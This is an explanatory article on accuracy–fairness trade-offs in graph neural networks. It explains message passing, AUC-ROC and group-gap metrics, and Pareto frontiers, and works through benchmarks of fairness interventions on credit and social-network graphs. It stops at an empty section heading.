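# Accuracy–fairness trade-offs in graph neural networks: reading plots of AUC-ROC against discrimination metrics

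## Graphs, demographic groups and the quantities on the plot

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the nodes of a graph. A graph consists of nodes, which may stand for people, bank accounts or web pages, and edges that each join two nodes. Most classifiers use the features of one item at a time, while a GNN combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, which often makes its predictions more accurate.

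When a graph's nodes are people, a model's predictions can also favour one demographic group over another. Researchers in fair graph learning measure the gap between groups and try to shrink it, which often reduces accuracy. They commonly plot each method as a point, with accuracy on one axis and the gap on the other. Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, drew such plots for methods that flag misinformation spreaders on social media. An ideal method would be in the bottom right corner of their plots, where accuracy is high and the gap is small.

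### A credit decision on a graph

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built two graphs from lending records, and many later researchers have reused these graphs. The German credit graph has 1,000 nodes, each a client of a German bank, and the model classifies the clients as good or bad credit risks. Gender is the sensitive attribute, which defines the groups whose outcomes researchers compare. The Credit defaulter graph has 30,000 nodes, with age as the sensitive attribute, and the model predicts who will default on a credit card payment. Both tasks are node classification, in which the model learns from nodes with known labels and predicts the labels of the rest.

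An edge in these graphs records a similarity that Agarwal and colleagues computed between two clients' accounts, or between their spending and payment patterns, so connected clients need not know each other. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, instead used connections that people made themselves. They sampled two graphs, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, from the most popular social network in Slovakia. Each edge is a friendship, the label is the field in which a user works, and the sensitive attribute is which of two regions the user belongs to. Pokec-z has 67,797 users, and the model trains on the labels of only 500 of them. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, cite evidence that credit scoring with social-network information has also led to discriminatory decisions outside the benchmarks.

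### Message passing

GNNs work by message passing. In each round, every node collects the numbers that currently represent its neighbours, reduces them to one summary and merges the summary with its own numbers. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Dai and Wang, the new representation of node v is

h′(v) = COMBINE( h(v), AGGREGATE{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

where h(v) starts out as the node's raw features.

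The simplest way to do both steps is to take an average. For example, if a bank client has no late payments and their three neighbours have two, three and three, the average over all four people is (0 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2. After one round, the client's late-payment value is therefore 2, although this client has always paid on time. A second round brings in the neighbours of neighbours, because each neighbour's value already includes theirs after the first.

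Working GNNs also multiply the values by weights learned in training, apply a nonlinear function after each round, and turn the final numbers into a score for each node. If the weights on the neighbours are all zero, the GNN reduces to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses node features and ignores the edges. Researchers often run an MLP alongside a GNN because the difference between their results gives a rough idea of what the edges contribute.

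### How edges carry group membership

On many graphs, deleting the column that records gender or region removes little information about that attribute, because of homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes with the same label or the same sensitive attribute. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) counts homophily among the main reasons GNNs succeed. Averaging over neighbours cancels noise when they tend to share a label, but it also sharpens the difference between groups when they share a gender or region.

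*Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines the homophily ratio as the number of edges that join members of the same group divided by the total number of edges. By Dai and Wang's counts, 842,961 of the 882,765 edges in Pokec-z join users from the same region, a ratio of 0.955. The larger region has 1.84 times as many users as the smaller, so edges placed at random would give a ratio of about 0.54. For Pokec-n, the ratio is 0.957, against roughly 0.59 for random edges. The gap is much smaller, 0.73 against 0.61, in a third graph from Dai and Wang, which links 403 NBA players through Twitter and separates US players from overseas players. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46,134 of the 66,569 Pokec-n users, or 69%, have no neighbour from the other region.

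An invented example shows how this undoes the deletion. Suppose the region column is gone, but another feature still differs slightly between the two regions. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and its mean is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. Guessing a user's region from the sign of that feature is right 69% of the time. Now suppose we replace the user's own value with the average over sixteen neighbours whose values vary independently.

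- If all sixteen come from the user's region, the average still centres on +0.5 or −0.5, but its standard deviation falls to 0.25, and the guess is right 98% of the time.
- If twelve of the sixteen do, the guess is right 84% of the time.
- If eight do, the average centres on zero for everyone and the guess is no better than a coin toss.

The model does not need the neighbours' region as an input, because averaging removes the individual variation that had been hiding a small group difference.

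Yang and colleagues prove a related result for a linear detector, a function that scores how strongly a node's features indicate each group. If the detector already gives the correct group a higher score on average, adding the neighbours' average features to the node's own widens the margin under homophily. Their definitions imply that the margin is multiplied by 1 + P(same) − P(different), where P(same) and P(different) are the probabilities of drawing a neighbour from the node's own group and from the other group. This factor is above 1 under homophily. They also trained a predictor of the sensitive attribute on real features before and after message passing, and it was more confident of the true group after message passing.

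Edges can even produce a group difference where the features had none. In *EDITS*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) generated 1,000 nodes, half men and half women, and drew two features for everyone from the same distribution. They then wired the men with the highest feature totals into one community, the women with the lowest totals into another, and everybody else into a third. One pass of propagation pulled the two groups' feature distributions apart. The design is extreme because the researchers used the features to choose the communities, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in real networks. In a companion experiment, the features differed sharply between men and women, the edges were random, and propagation brought the groups closer together. Whether message passing widens the gap therefore depends on which nodes are connected.

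### AUC-ROC and the gaps between groups

The accuracy axis usually shows AUC-ROC, the probability that a random positive node scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUC-ROC = (pairs in which the positive node scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positive nodes × number of negative nodes)

AUC-ROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off for a positive prediction falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability above. Random scores give an area of 0.5 on average, and a model that scores every positive node above every negative one gives 1.

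Most discrimination metrics, by contrast, need actual decisions. Write ŷ = 1 when a node's score is above a chosen threshold and ŷ = 0 otherwise, y for the true label and s for the group. The statistical parity gap is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = B) |

In a lending case where a positive prediction means a loan, ΔSP is the difference in approval rates. It takes no account of who would repay, a limitation that Chen and colleagues point out. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

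ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = A) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = B) |

Each of these probabilities is a true positive rate, here the share of good borrowers who get the loan. Equalised odds is a stricter standard. It requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, the share of bad borrowers who get the loan anyway. Spinelli and colleagues turn it into a single number by taking the larger of the two differences:

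Equalised odds gap = max( ΔTPR, ΔFPR )

Here ΔTPR is the same quantity as ΔEO, and ΔFPR is the corresponding gap among people whose true label is negative. With more than two groups, each is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate.

The choice of which label to code as positive affects ΔEO, but not ΔSP or the equalised odds gap. If the positive label is "will default" instead of "will repay", ΔEO compares how well the model identifies defaulters in each group, rather than how well it identifies good borrowers. ΔSP stays the same because the gap in refusals is as large as the gap in approvals, and the equalised odds gap stays the same because it covers both defaulters and good borrowers.

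### Eight nodes by hand

The following eight nodes are invented. Each group has four nodes, two labeled positive and two labeled negative. The last column shows the result of applying a threshold of 0.5.

| Group | True label | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.9 | positive |
| A | positive | 0.7 | positive |
| A | negative | 0.6 | positive |
| A | negative | 0.2 | negative |
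| B | positive | 0.8 | positive |
| B | positive | 0.4 | negative |
| B | negative | 0.3 | negative |
| B | negative | 0.1 | negative |

Four positive and four negative nodes make sixteen positive-negative pairs. The positive nodes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score higher than all four negative nodes, giving twelve correctly ordered pairs. The positive node at 0.4 scores higher than the negative nodes at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6, which adds three more. Fifteen of the sixteen pairs are correctly ordered, so AUC-ROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

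ΔSP compares the rates of positive predictions in the two groups. Group A has three out of four and group B has one out of four, so the gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. ΔEO compares these rates among the truly positive nodes only. The model correctly identifies both in group A and one of two in group B, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Among the truly negative nodes, group A has one false positive out of two and group B has none, which is also a difference of 0.5. The equalised odds gap is 0.5 too.

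On a plot of AUC-ROC against either gap, this model is the point (0.94, 0.5). Its ranking is nearly perfect, but both gaps are 50 percentage points, even though the two groups have identical base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive). Changing the threshold could change the gaps but would not change AUC-ROC.

### One symbol, two formulas

The names of these metrics vary more than their formulas. Neo and colleagues call one of theirs "Equality of Odds", or EOO, but its formula compares only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap. Conversely, Spinelli and colleagues write ΔEO for the equalised odds gap. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses ΔEO for both gaps, in two consecutive formulas. Yang and colleagues call the statistical parity gap DP, for demographic parity.

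Every gap in the eight-node example equals 0.5, so the example doesn't show the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds. The two gaps differ if the score of group B's weaker positive node rises from 0.4 to 0.55. That node still scores below the negative node at 0.6, so AUC-ROC remains 15/16. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 1, which reduces the equal opportunity gap to zero, but the false positive in group A keeps the equalised odds gap at 0.5. Two researchers could therefore report "ΔEO" for this same model as 0 and 0.5. A reader has to check the formula before comparing columns headed EO across papers.

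### The same quantities on real graphs

In 2021, Dai and Wang used these metrics to examine what the edges add. They trained an MLP and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN built on weighted averaging, on the same three graphs, five times each. The averages are in percent, so a ΔSP of 9.9 means a difference of 9.9 percentage points.

| Graph | Model | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
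| Pokec-z | MLP | 71.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 77.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-n | MLP | 68.2 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 75.1 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| NBA | MLP | 73.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| NBA | GCN | 78.3 | 7.9 | 17.8 |

On all three graphs, the GCN ranks people better than the MLP but has larger gaps between demographic groups, so its point is further right and higher on a plot with AUC-ROC on the horizontal axis. The evidence for an increase in ΔSP is weak on the NBA graph, where it rose by 1.9 points and the reported spread across runs was 1.5 points for the MLP and 1.3 for the GCN. The increases on the two Pokec graphs are far larger than spreads of that size.

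Later papers have not reproduced these effect sizes. For a plain GCN on Pokec-z, Dong and colleagues measured a ΔSP of 5.7, and in 2024 Yang and colleagues measured 3.95, well under half the original figure. The set-ups differ. For example, the 2024 version of the dataset has 277 features per user, while the 2021 version had 59. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

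Neo and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the sensitive attribute. Their Reddit graph has 9,892 users, the sensitive attribute is political leaning, and the positive label marks users who share more links to misinformation than to real news. They ran four anomaly detectors, which look for unusual nodes without training on labels, with and without political leaning among the features. For VGOD, the most accurate of the four, AUC-ROC was 0.721 both times, and deletion changed the equal opportunity gap from 0.472 to 0.471. CoNAD and DOMINANT changed by at most 0.001 on either measure. Only CoLA changed much, with its gap falling from 0.177 to 0.035. But CoLA's AUC-ROC was about 0.45, worse than random scores, so its improvement is weak evidence about detectors accurate enough to use.

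That experiment shows that deletion can fail almost completely, but it does not show that the edges caused the failure. Each user's features included a numerical summary of the user's posts, and what people write about politics can reveal their leaning even without information from their neighbours.

### Where interventions act

An intervention is a change to the data, the training or the predictions that is meant to reduce a discrimination metric. Several of those that recur on the plots act before the GNN trains:

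- Deletion of the sensitive attribute takes the recorded group membership out of the node features and leaves everything else alone.
- EDITS, by Dong and colleagues, reweights features and adds or removes edges until the groups' feature distributions are closer, both before and after propagation.
- Fairwalk alters node2vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each node from random walks over the graph: in 2019 Rahman, Surma and colleagues, in *Fairwalk*, gave each group among a node's neighbours the same chance of receiving the next step, whatever the group's size.

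Others act while the GNN trains:

- FairDrop, by Spinelli and colleagues, draws a new random copy of the graph for every pass through the training data and drops same-group edges more often than cross-group edges.
- FairGNN, by Dai and Wang, trains an adversary to guess the sensitive attribute from the GNN's node representations, and trains the GNN to make those guesses fail.
- NIFTY, by Agarwal and colleagues, trains the GNN to give a node nearly the same representation after a flip of its sensitive attribute or a small random change to its other features and edges.
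- FairSIN, by Yang and colleagues, adds to each node an estimate of the average features of its other-group neighbours ahead of message passing, either once as a preparation of the data or in every layer during training.

A third option is to intervene after training. Dai and Wang use "post-processing" for methods that change the predicted labels, for example by turning some refusals into approvals. Chen and colleagues use it for methods that remove group information from the finished node representations. None of the seven interventions above fits either description.

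Researchers classify these methods differently. Chen and colleagues file FairGNN under post-processing, although its adversary works during training. They file EDITS under training, although Dong and colleagues' method finishes editing the graph before any GNN uses it. Spinelli and colleagues call FairDrop preprocessing, although it makes a new graph for each training pass.

A graph edited before training can be reused with any number of different GNNs, while a method built into training needs a new run for each one. But, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, the editing isn't guided by the predictions it is supposed to improve. It can also make those predictions less fair. When Neo and colleagues applied EDITS to their Twitter graph, three of the four detectors became more accurate, but their gaps between political groups grew.

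## Pareto dominance and what the frontier region means

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. On a plot of AUC-ROC against a discrimination metric Δ, model i dominates model j when

AUC(i) ≥ AUC(j) and Δ(i) ≤ Δ(j), with at least one strict inequality.

Someone who cares only about AUC-ROC and the discrimination metric has no reason to choose a dominated model. In many pairs, though, neither model dominates the other. On all three of Dai and Wang's graphs, for example, the GCN has the higher AUC-ROC and the MLP has the smaller gaps.

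The empirical frontier of a comparison is the set of models that no other model in it dominates. Many papers call this the Pareto frontier or Pareto front. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2021) found one for a neural network by training many candidates, measuring each on test data and discarding the dominated ones. They leave the choice among the remaining models to a practitioner or a regulator.

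### A benchmark of eight interventions

In 2023, papers on fair GNNs used different metrics, data splits and tuning procedures, which made their results hard to compare. In *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, Merchant and Castillo (2023) therefore ran eight interventions in a single set-up. They used the German credit, Credit defaulter, Pokec-z and Penn94 graphs. Penn94 links about 41,000 Facebook users by friendship, and the model predicts their graduation year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On each graph they trained three GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN), which differ in how they combine a node's neighbours. They averaged every result over five runs.

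Three of the interventions are EDITS, NIFTY and deletion of the sensitive attribute, which Merchant and Castillo call Unaware. They built the other five themselves:

- PFR-X replaces the node features with new ones that keep much of the original information but bring similarly ranked people from the two groups closer together. On the German graph, the ranking uses the size of the loan.
- PFR-A does the same to a numerical summary of each node's position in the graph, then builds new edges from the result.
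- PFR-AX changes both features and edges.
- PostProcess+ acts after training. It picks a random fraction of the protected group's negative predictions and turns them positive, using the fraction that gives the lowest ΔSP.
- PostProcess- flips fewer predictions, aiming for a ΔSP halfway between that of PostProcess+ and that of the unmodified model.

The plots leave out any intervention that lowered AUC-ROC by more than 5% of the unmodified model's value. The unmodified GCN has an AUC-ROC of 0.687 on the German graph, so the cut-off there is about 0.653. PFR-A, PFR-X and all the GIN results appear only in a table.

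### Nine models on the German graph

The table below gives Merchant and Castillo's GCN averages on the German graph, ordered from highest to lowest AUC-ROC. ΔSP is in percentage points. The last column comes from applying the definition of dominance to their numbers.

| Model | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFR-X | 0.698 | 4.204 | none |
| EDITS | 0.695 | 3.625 | none |
| Unaware | 0.688 | 2.878 | none |
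| Unmodified GCN | 0.687 | 5.156 | PFR-X, EDITS, Unaware |
| PostProcess- | 0.682 | 3.250 | Unaware |
| PostProcess+ | 0.670 | 1.082 | none |
| NIFTY | 0.658 | 2.182 | PostProcess+ |
| PFR-A | 0.643 | 2.068 | PostProcess+ |
| PFR-AX | 0.638 | 3.878 | six models |

In a table sorted this way, with no ties in AUC-ROC, a model is on the frontier if its gap is smaller than every gap above it. Here the frontier consists of PFR-X, EDITS, Unaware and PostProcess+. (With ΔEO in place of ΔSP, the unmodified GCN joins the frontier and PostProcess+ drops out.)

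Three interventions have a higher AUC-ROC and a smaller gap than the unmodified GCN, so on these averages its gap could shrink without any loss in AUC-ROC. There is a trade-off only among the four frontier models, where those with smaller gaps also have lower AUC-ROC.

Merchant and Castillo report that PFR-AX and PostProcess- offer better trade-offs than the other baselines on the German and Credit graphs. Neither is on the frontier for this GCN. Unaware, which only deletes a column of the data, has an AUC-ROC 0.006 higher than that of PostProcess- and a gap 0.37 points smaller.

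They also say that, on the German graph, PFR-AX cut ΔSP by up to 70% with an AUC-ROC loss below 5%, and PostProcess- cut it by up to 80% with a loss below 1%. In their table, however, PFR-AX reached 70% only with GIN, where AUC-ROC fell by 17%, and PostProcess- cut ΔSP by 30% to 37%, depending on the GNN. The cuts of nearly 80% came from PostProcess+, which lowered AUC-ROC by 1.2% with GraphSAGE and 2.5% with GCN.

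### The staircase

A frontier answers a practical question: among the tested models with an AUC-ROC of at least a, what is the smallest gap? In symbols,

g(a) = min{ Δ(i) : AUC(i) ≥ a }

For the nine German models, the answers are:

| Required AUC-ROC | Smallest tested ΔSP | Model |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.670 | 1.082 | PostProcess+ |
| above 0.670, up to 0.688 | 2.878 | Unaware |
| above 0.688, up to 0.695 | 3.625 | EDITS |
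| above 0.695, up to 0.698 | 4.204 | PFR-X |
| above 0.698 | no tested model | – |

The graph of g, with AUC-ROC on the horizontal axis, is a staircase that rises to the right and jumps at each frontier model. The dominated region lies above and to the left of the staircase. For any point there, some tested model is at least as accurate and has a gap at least as small.

The ideal corner, where AUC-ROC is 1 and the gap is 0, lies on the other side of the staircase, usually far outside the printed plot. Merchant and Castillo's German plot covers AUC-ROC values of roughly 0.65 to 0.70, so even a model in its bottom right corner has a mediocre AUC-ROC.

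A new model changes the frontier only if its point lies beyond the staircase. A model with an AUC-ROC of 0.680 and a ΔSP of 2.0 would join the four frontier models without displacing any. A model with an AUC-ROC of 0.690 and a ΔSP of 2.5 would dominate Unaware and replace it.

Points can also lie exactly on an edge of the staircase. On Pokec-z, the unmodified GCN and Unaware both have an AUC-ROC of 0.701, but the GCN has a gap of 0.530 points and Unaware has a gap of 0.378. Unaware dominates because it has the same AUC-ROC and a smaller gap. Wei and Niethammer would call the unmodified GCN weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no model beats it on both axes. The tie may be due only to rounding to three decimals.

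### The other eleven frontiers

Four graphs and three GNNs give twelve comparisons. Repeating the German exercise on the rest of Merchant and Castillo's table shows how often each model is on the frontier for AUC-ROC and ΔSP:

| Model | Frontiers, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Unaware | 7 |
| PFR-X | 7 |
| Unmodified GNN | 4 |
| PostProcess+ | 4 |
| NIFTY | 4 |
| PFR-AX | 3 |
| PostProcess- | 2 |
| EDITS | 2 (out of 9) |
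| PFR-A | 1 |

EDITS ran out of memory on Pokec-z, so it appears in only nine comparisons. The unmodified GIN and PostProcess- have identical averages on Pokec-z, and both count as frontier models there because neither is better than the other.

These counts support Merchant and Castillo's main conclusion that no intervention offers the best trade-off for every graph and GNN. Even the two most frequent frontier members perform badly in some comparisons. With GCN on the Credit graph, PFR-X has both the highest AUC-ROC (0.735) and the smallest ΔSP (0.316). It therefore dominates the other eight models, and the frontier is a single point with no trade-off. Unaware, which deletes the sensitive attribute, has the lowest AUC-ROC (0.681) and the largest ΔSP (6.194), so the deletion made the model worse on both axes.

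EDITS raised AUC-ROC in five of its nine comparisons, so the counts do not support their description of it as an intervention that sacrifices a lot of accuracy for small gains.

Leaving models out of a plot can also hide part of the frontier. For GCN on Pokec-z, Unaware, PFR-A and PFR-X are all on the frontier in the full table. The 5% rule excludes PFR-A and PFR-X from the plot because they lost 5.8% and 12.1% of AUC-ROC, so Unaware appears to be the only frontier model. The rule makes sense for readers who would never accept such a loss, but it prevents others from judging the low-accuracy end of the frontier.

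### Three orientations of the same plot

The ideal corner moves with the axes:

| Source | Quantities plotted | Ideal corner | Region a point dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and Castillo | AUC-ROC across, gap upwards | bottom right | above and to the left |
| Chang and colleagues | gap across, AUC-ROC upwards | upper left | below and to the right |
| Badaoui and colleagues | AUC and 100 − gap | upper right | below and to the left |

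*Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed DEFEND, a detector that tries to separate group information from the rest of each node's representation. In the paper's plots, methods at the upper right are accurate but unfair, and methods at the lower left are fair but inaccurate, so the ideal is at the upper left. The gap axis is logarithmic, so it cannot show a gap of zero, and a fall from 10 points to 1 takes up as much room as a fall from 1 to 0.1. *FairProp* (2026) also put the ideal at the upper left.

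The plots with rescaled gaps come from *FAROS* (Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues, 2025), which studies link prediction, the task of predicting which pairs of nodes share an edge. A generator produces synthetic graphs for training the link prediction model, and partway through generation FAROS switches the sensitive attribute of some nodes. This weakens the association between group membership and edges. The gaps compare pairs of nodes from the same group with pairs from different groups.

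One of the datasets Badaoui and colleagues used is CORA, a citation network of research papers in which the "sensitive attribute" is a paper's category. They trained link predictors on ten generated graphs per method. The unmodified generator gave an AUC of 89.39% and a ΔEO of 14.45%. FAROS-Prior, which draws the new attributes from the distribution that the generator learned, gave 89.08% and 4.30%. FAROS-Uniform, which draws them with equal probability, gave 84.72% and 3.90%. These three form the frontier for AUC and ΔEO. FAROS-Prior looks like the best trade-off because its ΔEO is about ten points lower than the unmodified generator's, while its AUC is only 0.31 points lower.

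Subtracting the gap from 100 flips the axis and leaves dominance unchanged, but it affects the percentage improvement. ΔEO falls by 70%, from 14.45 to 4.30. On the rescaled axis, the same change is a 12% rise, from 85.55 to 95.70.

### Models that nobody has tested

The staircase describes a list of tested models. The attainable frontier describes the best combinations that any model of a stated class could reach on the underlying population. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it, for plain accuracy, as

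τ*(ψ) = min{ Δ(h) : h in H, accuracy(h) ≥ ψ }

This has the same form as g(a), except that the class H (for example, all neural networks of some design) replaces the list of tested models, and values over the full data distribution replace measurements on a test set. Enlarging the class can only move this frontier towards the ideal corner or leave it where it is, so a statement about "the" attainable frontier is incomplete without the class.

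Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, define the frontier as the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve under given fairness constraints, with unlimited data and computing power. They attribute the gap between a tested model and this frontier to choices made in developing the model. On standard tabular datasets, they found that the best existing interventions were already close to their estimate of the frontier. This does not necessarily hold for graphs, where a model can also use the edges.

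Limited data is one reason for a shortfall. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses this for linear regression with two groups, measuring unfairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors. A developer picks a target on the population frontier and estimates the model from a sample. The estimated model generally has a higher weighted error than the target. The extra error can also fall mostly on one group, so the developer gets a different compromise from the one intended. More data, better tuning or a new method could therefore produce a model beyond the staircase.

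The difference between the two frontiers matters in law. As *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) explains, US federal law can permit an algorithm that harms one group disproportionately if this is necessary for a legitimate business interest. A critic can respond by producing an equally accurate but less discriminatory alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that no such alternative exists if and only if the algorithm is on the population frontier. Because regulators have only finite data, the paper also proposes a statistical test.

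An empirical frontier is therefore much stronger evidence that an alternative exists than that none does. If Unaware dominates a lender's model on fresh data, the lender has a better alternative to account for. If no model in the comparison dominates the lender's, the comparison may have included too few models or only weak ones. The data need to be fresh because, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) finds, formal definitions of such alternatives run into fundamental problems without held-out data on which to compare the models.

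### Lines between points

Many plots join the frontier points with straight lines. On the German graph, the midpoint of such a line between Unaware and PostProcess+ has an AUC-ROC of 0.679 and a ΔSP of 1.98, but Merchant and Castillo tested no model there. Among the models they tested with an AUC-ROC of at least 0.679, the smallest ΔSP is 2.878, which is the value the staircase frontier gives.

The measured result for an intermediate setting need not fall on the line. For example, PostProcess- is a setting between the unmodified GCN and PostProcess+. At its ΔSP of 3.25, the straight line between those two models gives an AUC-ROC of 0.679, and the measured value was 0.682. This result is slightly above the line, but results for other intermediate settings may fall below it.

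It might seem that a lender could reach the midpoint by tossing a coin for each applicant to decide which of two models scores them. If both models favour the same group, the expected difference in approval rates is indeed the average of the two gaps. AUC-ROC doesn't average in the same way, because in half of the positive-negative pairs the two applicants receive scores from different models. Suppose that every score from one model is higher than every score from the other. The coin alone then decides the order of those mixed pairs, and they come out right half the time. Mixing Unaware and PostProcess+ in this way would give

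AUC-ROC = ½ × 0.679 + ½ × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

which is far below the 0.679 on the line. Putting the two models' scores on a common scale would help, but someone would still have to build the mixture and measure it.

### What a place on the frontier does not establish

If there are no ties, the model with the highest AUC-ROC and the model with the smallest fairness gap are always on the frontier, however badly they do on the other metric. In Chang and colleagues' results on the Reddit graph, VGOD trained with a penalty meant to reduce unfairness has the highest AUC-ROC, 75.68%, but its true positive rates for the two political groups differ by 42.72 percentage points (ΔEO). CoLA run after Fairwalk has the smallest ΔEO, 0.60 points, but its AUC-ROC is 51.12%, barely better than random scores.

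A small gap can also be meaningless. *FairGSE* (2025) points out that a model that predicts a positive outcome for everyone has a ΔSP and a ΔEO of zero. In the eight-node example, a threshold below 0.1 would make every prediction positive, while AUC-ROC would stay at 0.94. The resulting model would dominate the original without making any useful decisions.

A model can dominate another without making either group better off. Suppose one model approves loans for 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and another with the same AUC-ROC approves 45% of each. The second model dominates on AUC-ROC and ΔSP, even though both groups get fewer loans. Fallah and colleagues use a stricter definition of dominance, which also requires the error to be no higher in either group.

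**Statistical significance.** Unaware dominates PostProcess- on the German graph by only 0.37 points of ΔSP, but Merchant and Castillo's table gives no spread across runs. Their test set has 200 clients, so the five runs produce 1,000 predictions per model. Each group has fewer than 200 clients, so one changed prediction can move a run's ΔSP by more than 0.5 points and the five-run average by more than 0.1. Four changed predictions out of 1,000 could therefore eliminate that lead.

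Published standard deviations are often much larger than the differences that determine which methods are on the frontier. On CORA, FAROS-Uniform dominates FairWire, an earlier fair graph generator, by 1.3 points of AUC and 0.17 points of ΔEO. The standard deviations are 5.7 and 7.0 points for the two AUC values and 2.8 points for both ΔEO values.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, compared nine fair variants of a GNN with 19 other models, using plain accuracy and ΔSP. They place two of their variants exactly on the Pareto front, but in their published averages other models dominate both. One of the two has 70.18% accuracy and a ΔSP of 5.99 points. Reweighting, a method that ignores the graph, does slightly better on both measures, with 70.30% and 5.20 points. The standard deviations on these figures are 3.6 to 5.3 points,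 so the data give little basis for ranking the two models. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues write that the error bars rule out a claim to state-of-the-art performance.

Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one trained model on two random test splits of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and drew a trade-off curve for each. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve had clearly larger gaps. A reader who took the curves for two methods would have wrongly called one of them inferior. They propose computing a confidence interval around the attainable curve and calling a method suboptimal only if its gap lies above the interval.

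Moving between neighbouring models on a frontier can be a good or a bad trade. On the German graph, moving from Unaware to PostProcess+ lowers AUC-ROC by 0.018 and ΔSP by 1.8 percentage points, or about one point for each 0.01 of AUC-ROC. With GCN on Pokec-z, moving from PFR-A to its neighbour PFR-X lowers AUC-ROC by 0.044, more than twice as much, but lowers ΔSP only from 0.235 to 0.216 percentage points, a difference of about two people in every ten thousand. PFR-X is on the frontier only because no tested model has a smaller gap, and few people would accept that loss of AUC-ROC for such a small reduction in ΔSP.

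## What AUC-ROC leaves out

ΔSP and ΔEO depend on a threshold, but AUC-ROC does not, so changing the threshold can move a model's point on the plot only vertically.

### One ranking at nine thresholds

The eight nodes in the example all have different scores, so varying the threshold gives nine different sets of predictions. For each set, the table shows how many of the four nodes in each group receive a positive prediction. AUC-ROC is 15/16 regardless of the threshold.

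| Threshold | Positive in A | Positive in B | ΔSP | ΔEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/8 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5/8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6/8 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7/8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6/8 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 7/8 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6/8 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 5/8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/8 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 changes only the prediction for group B's lower-scoring positive node. ΔSP falls from 0.5 to 0.25, ΔEO falls from 0.5 to 0, and accuracy (the share of correct predictions) rises from 6/8 to 7/8. On a plot of AUC-ROC against either gap, the model at 0.35 dominates itself at 0.5. The gaps don't shrink steadily as the threshold falls, because each step adds a positive prediction in one group or the other. Both gaps are zero at 0.75 and at 0.25, where accuracy is 6/8,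 the same as at 0.5.

The right threshold depends on what the errors cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, start from calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are positive. The best threshold is then the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. A lender who loses three times as much by making a bad loan as by refusing a good borrower should use 0.75, and one who loses the same amount on either error should use 0.5. If the scores in the example were calibrated, the same model would produce no gap between the groups at the first lender's threshold and a gap of 50 percentage points at the second's.

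*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, recommends the default threshold of 0.5 only when the two labels are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally serious. The labels are 70% positive on the German graph and 78% positive on the Credit graph.

Anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the test results could report a gap of either 0 or 0.5 for the example. One safeguard is to choose the threshold on separate validation data and then keep it fixed. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a dataset of heart recordings, does this and acknowledges that its results are therefore sensitive to any shift in base rates or calibration between the validation and test data.

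### Predicting the same outcome for everyone

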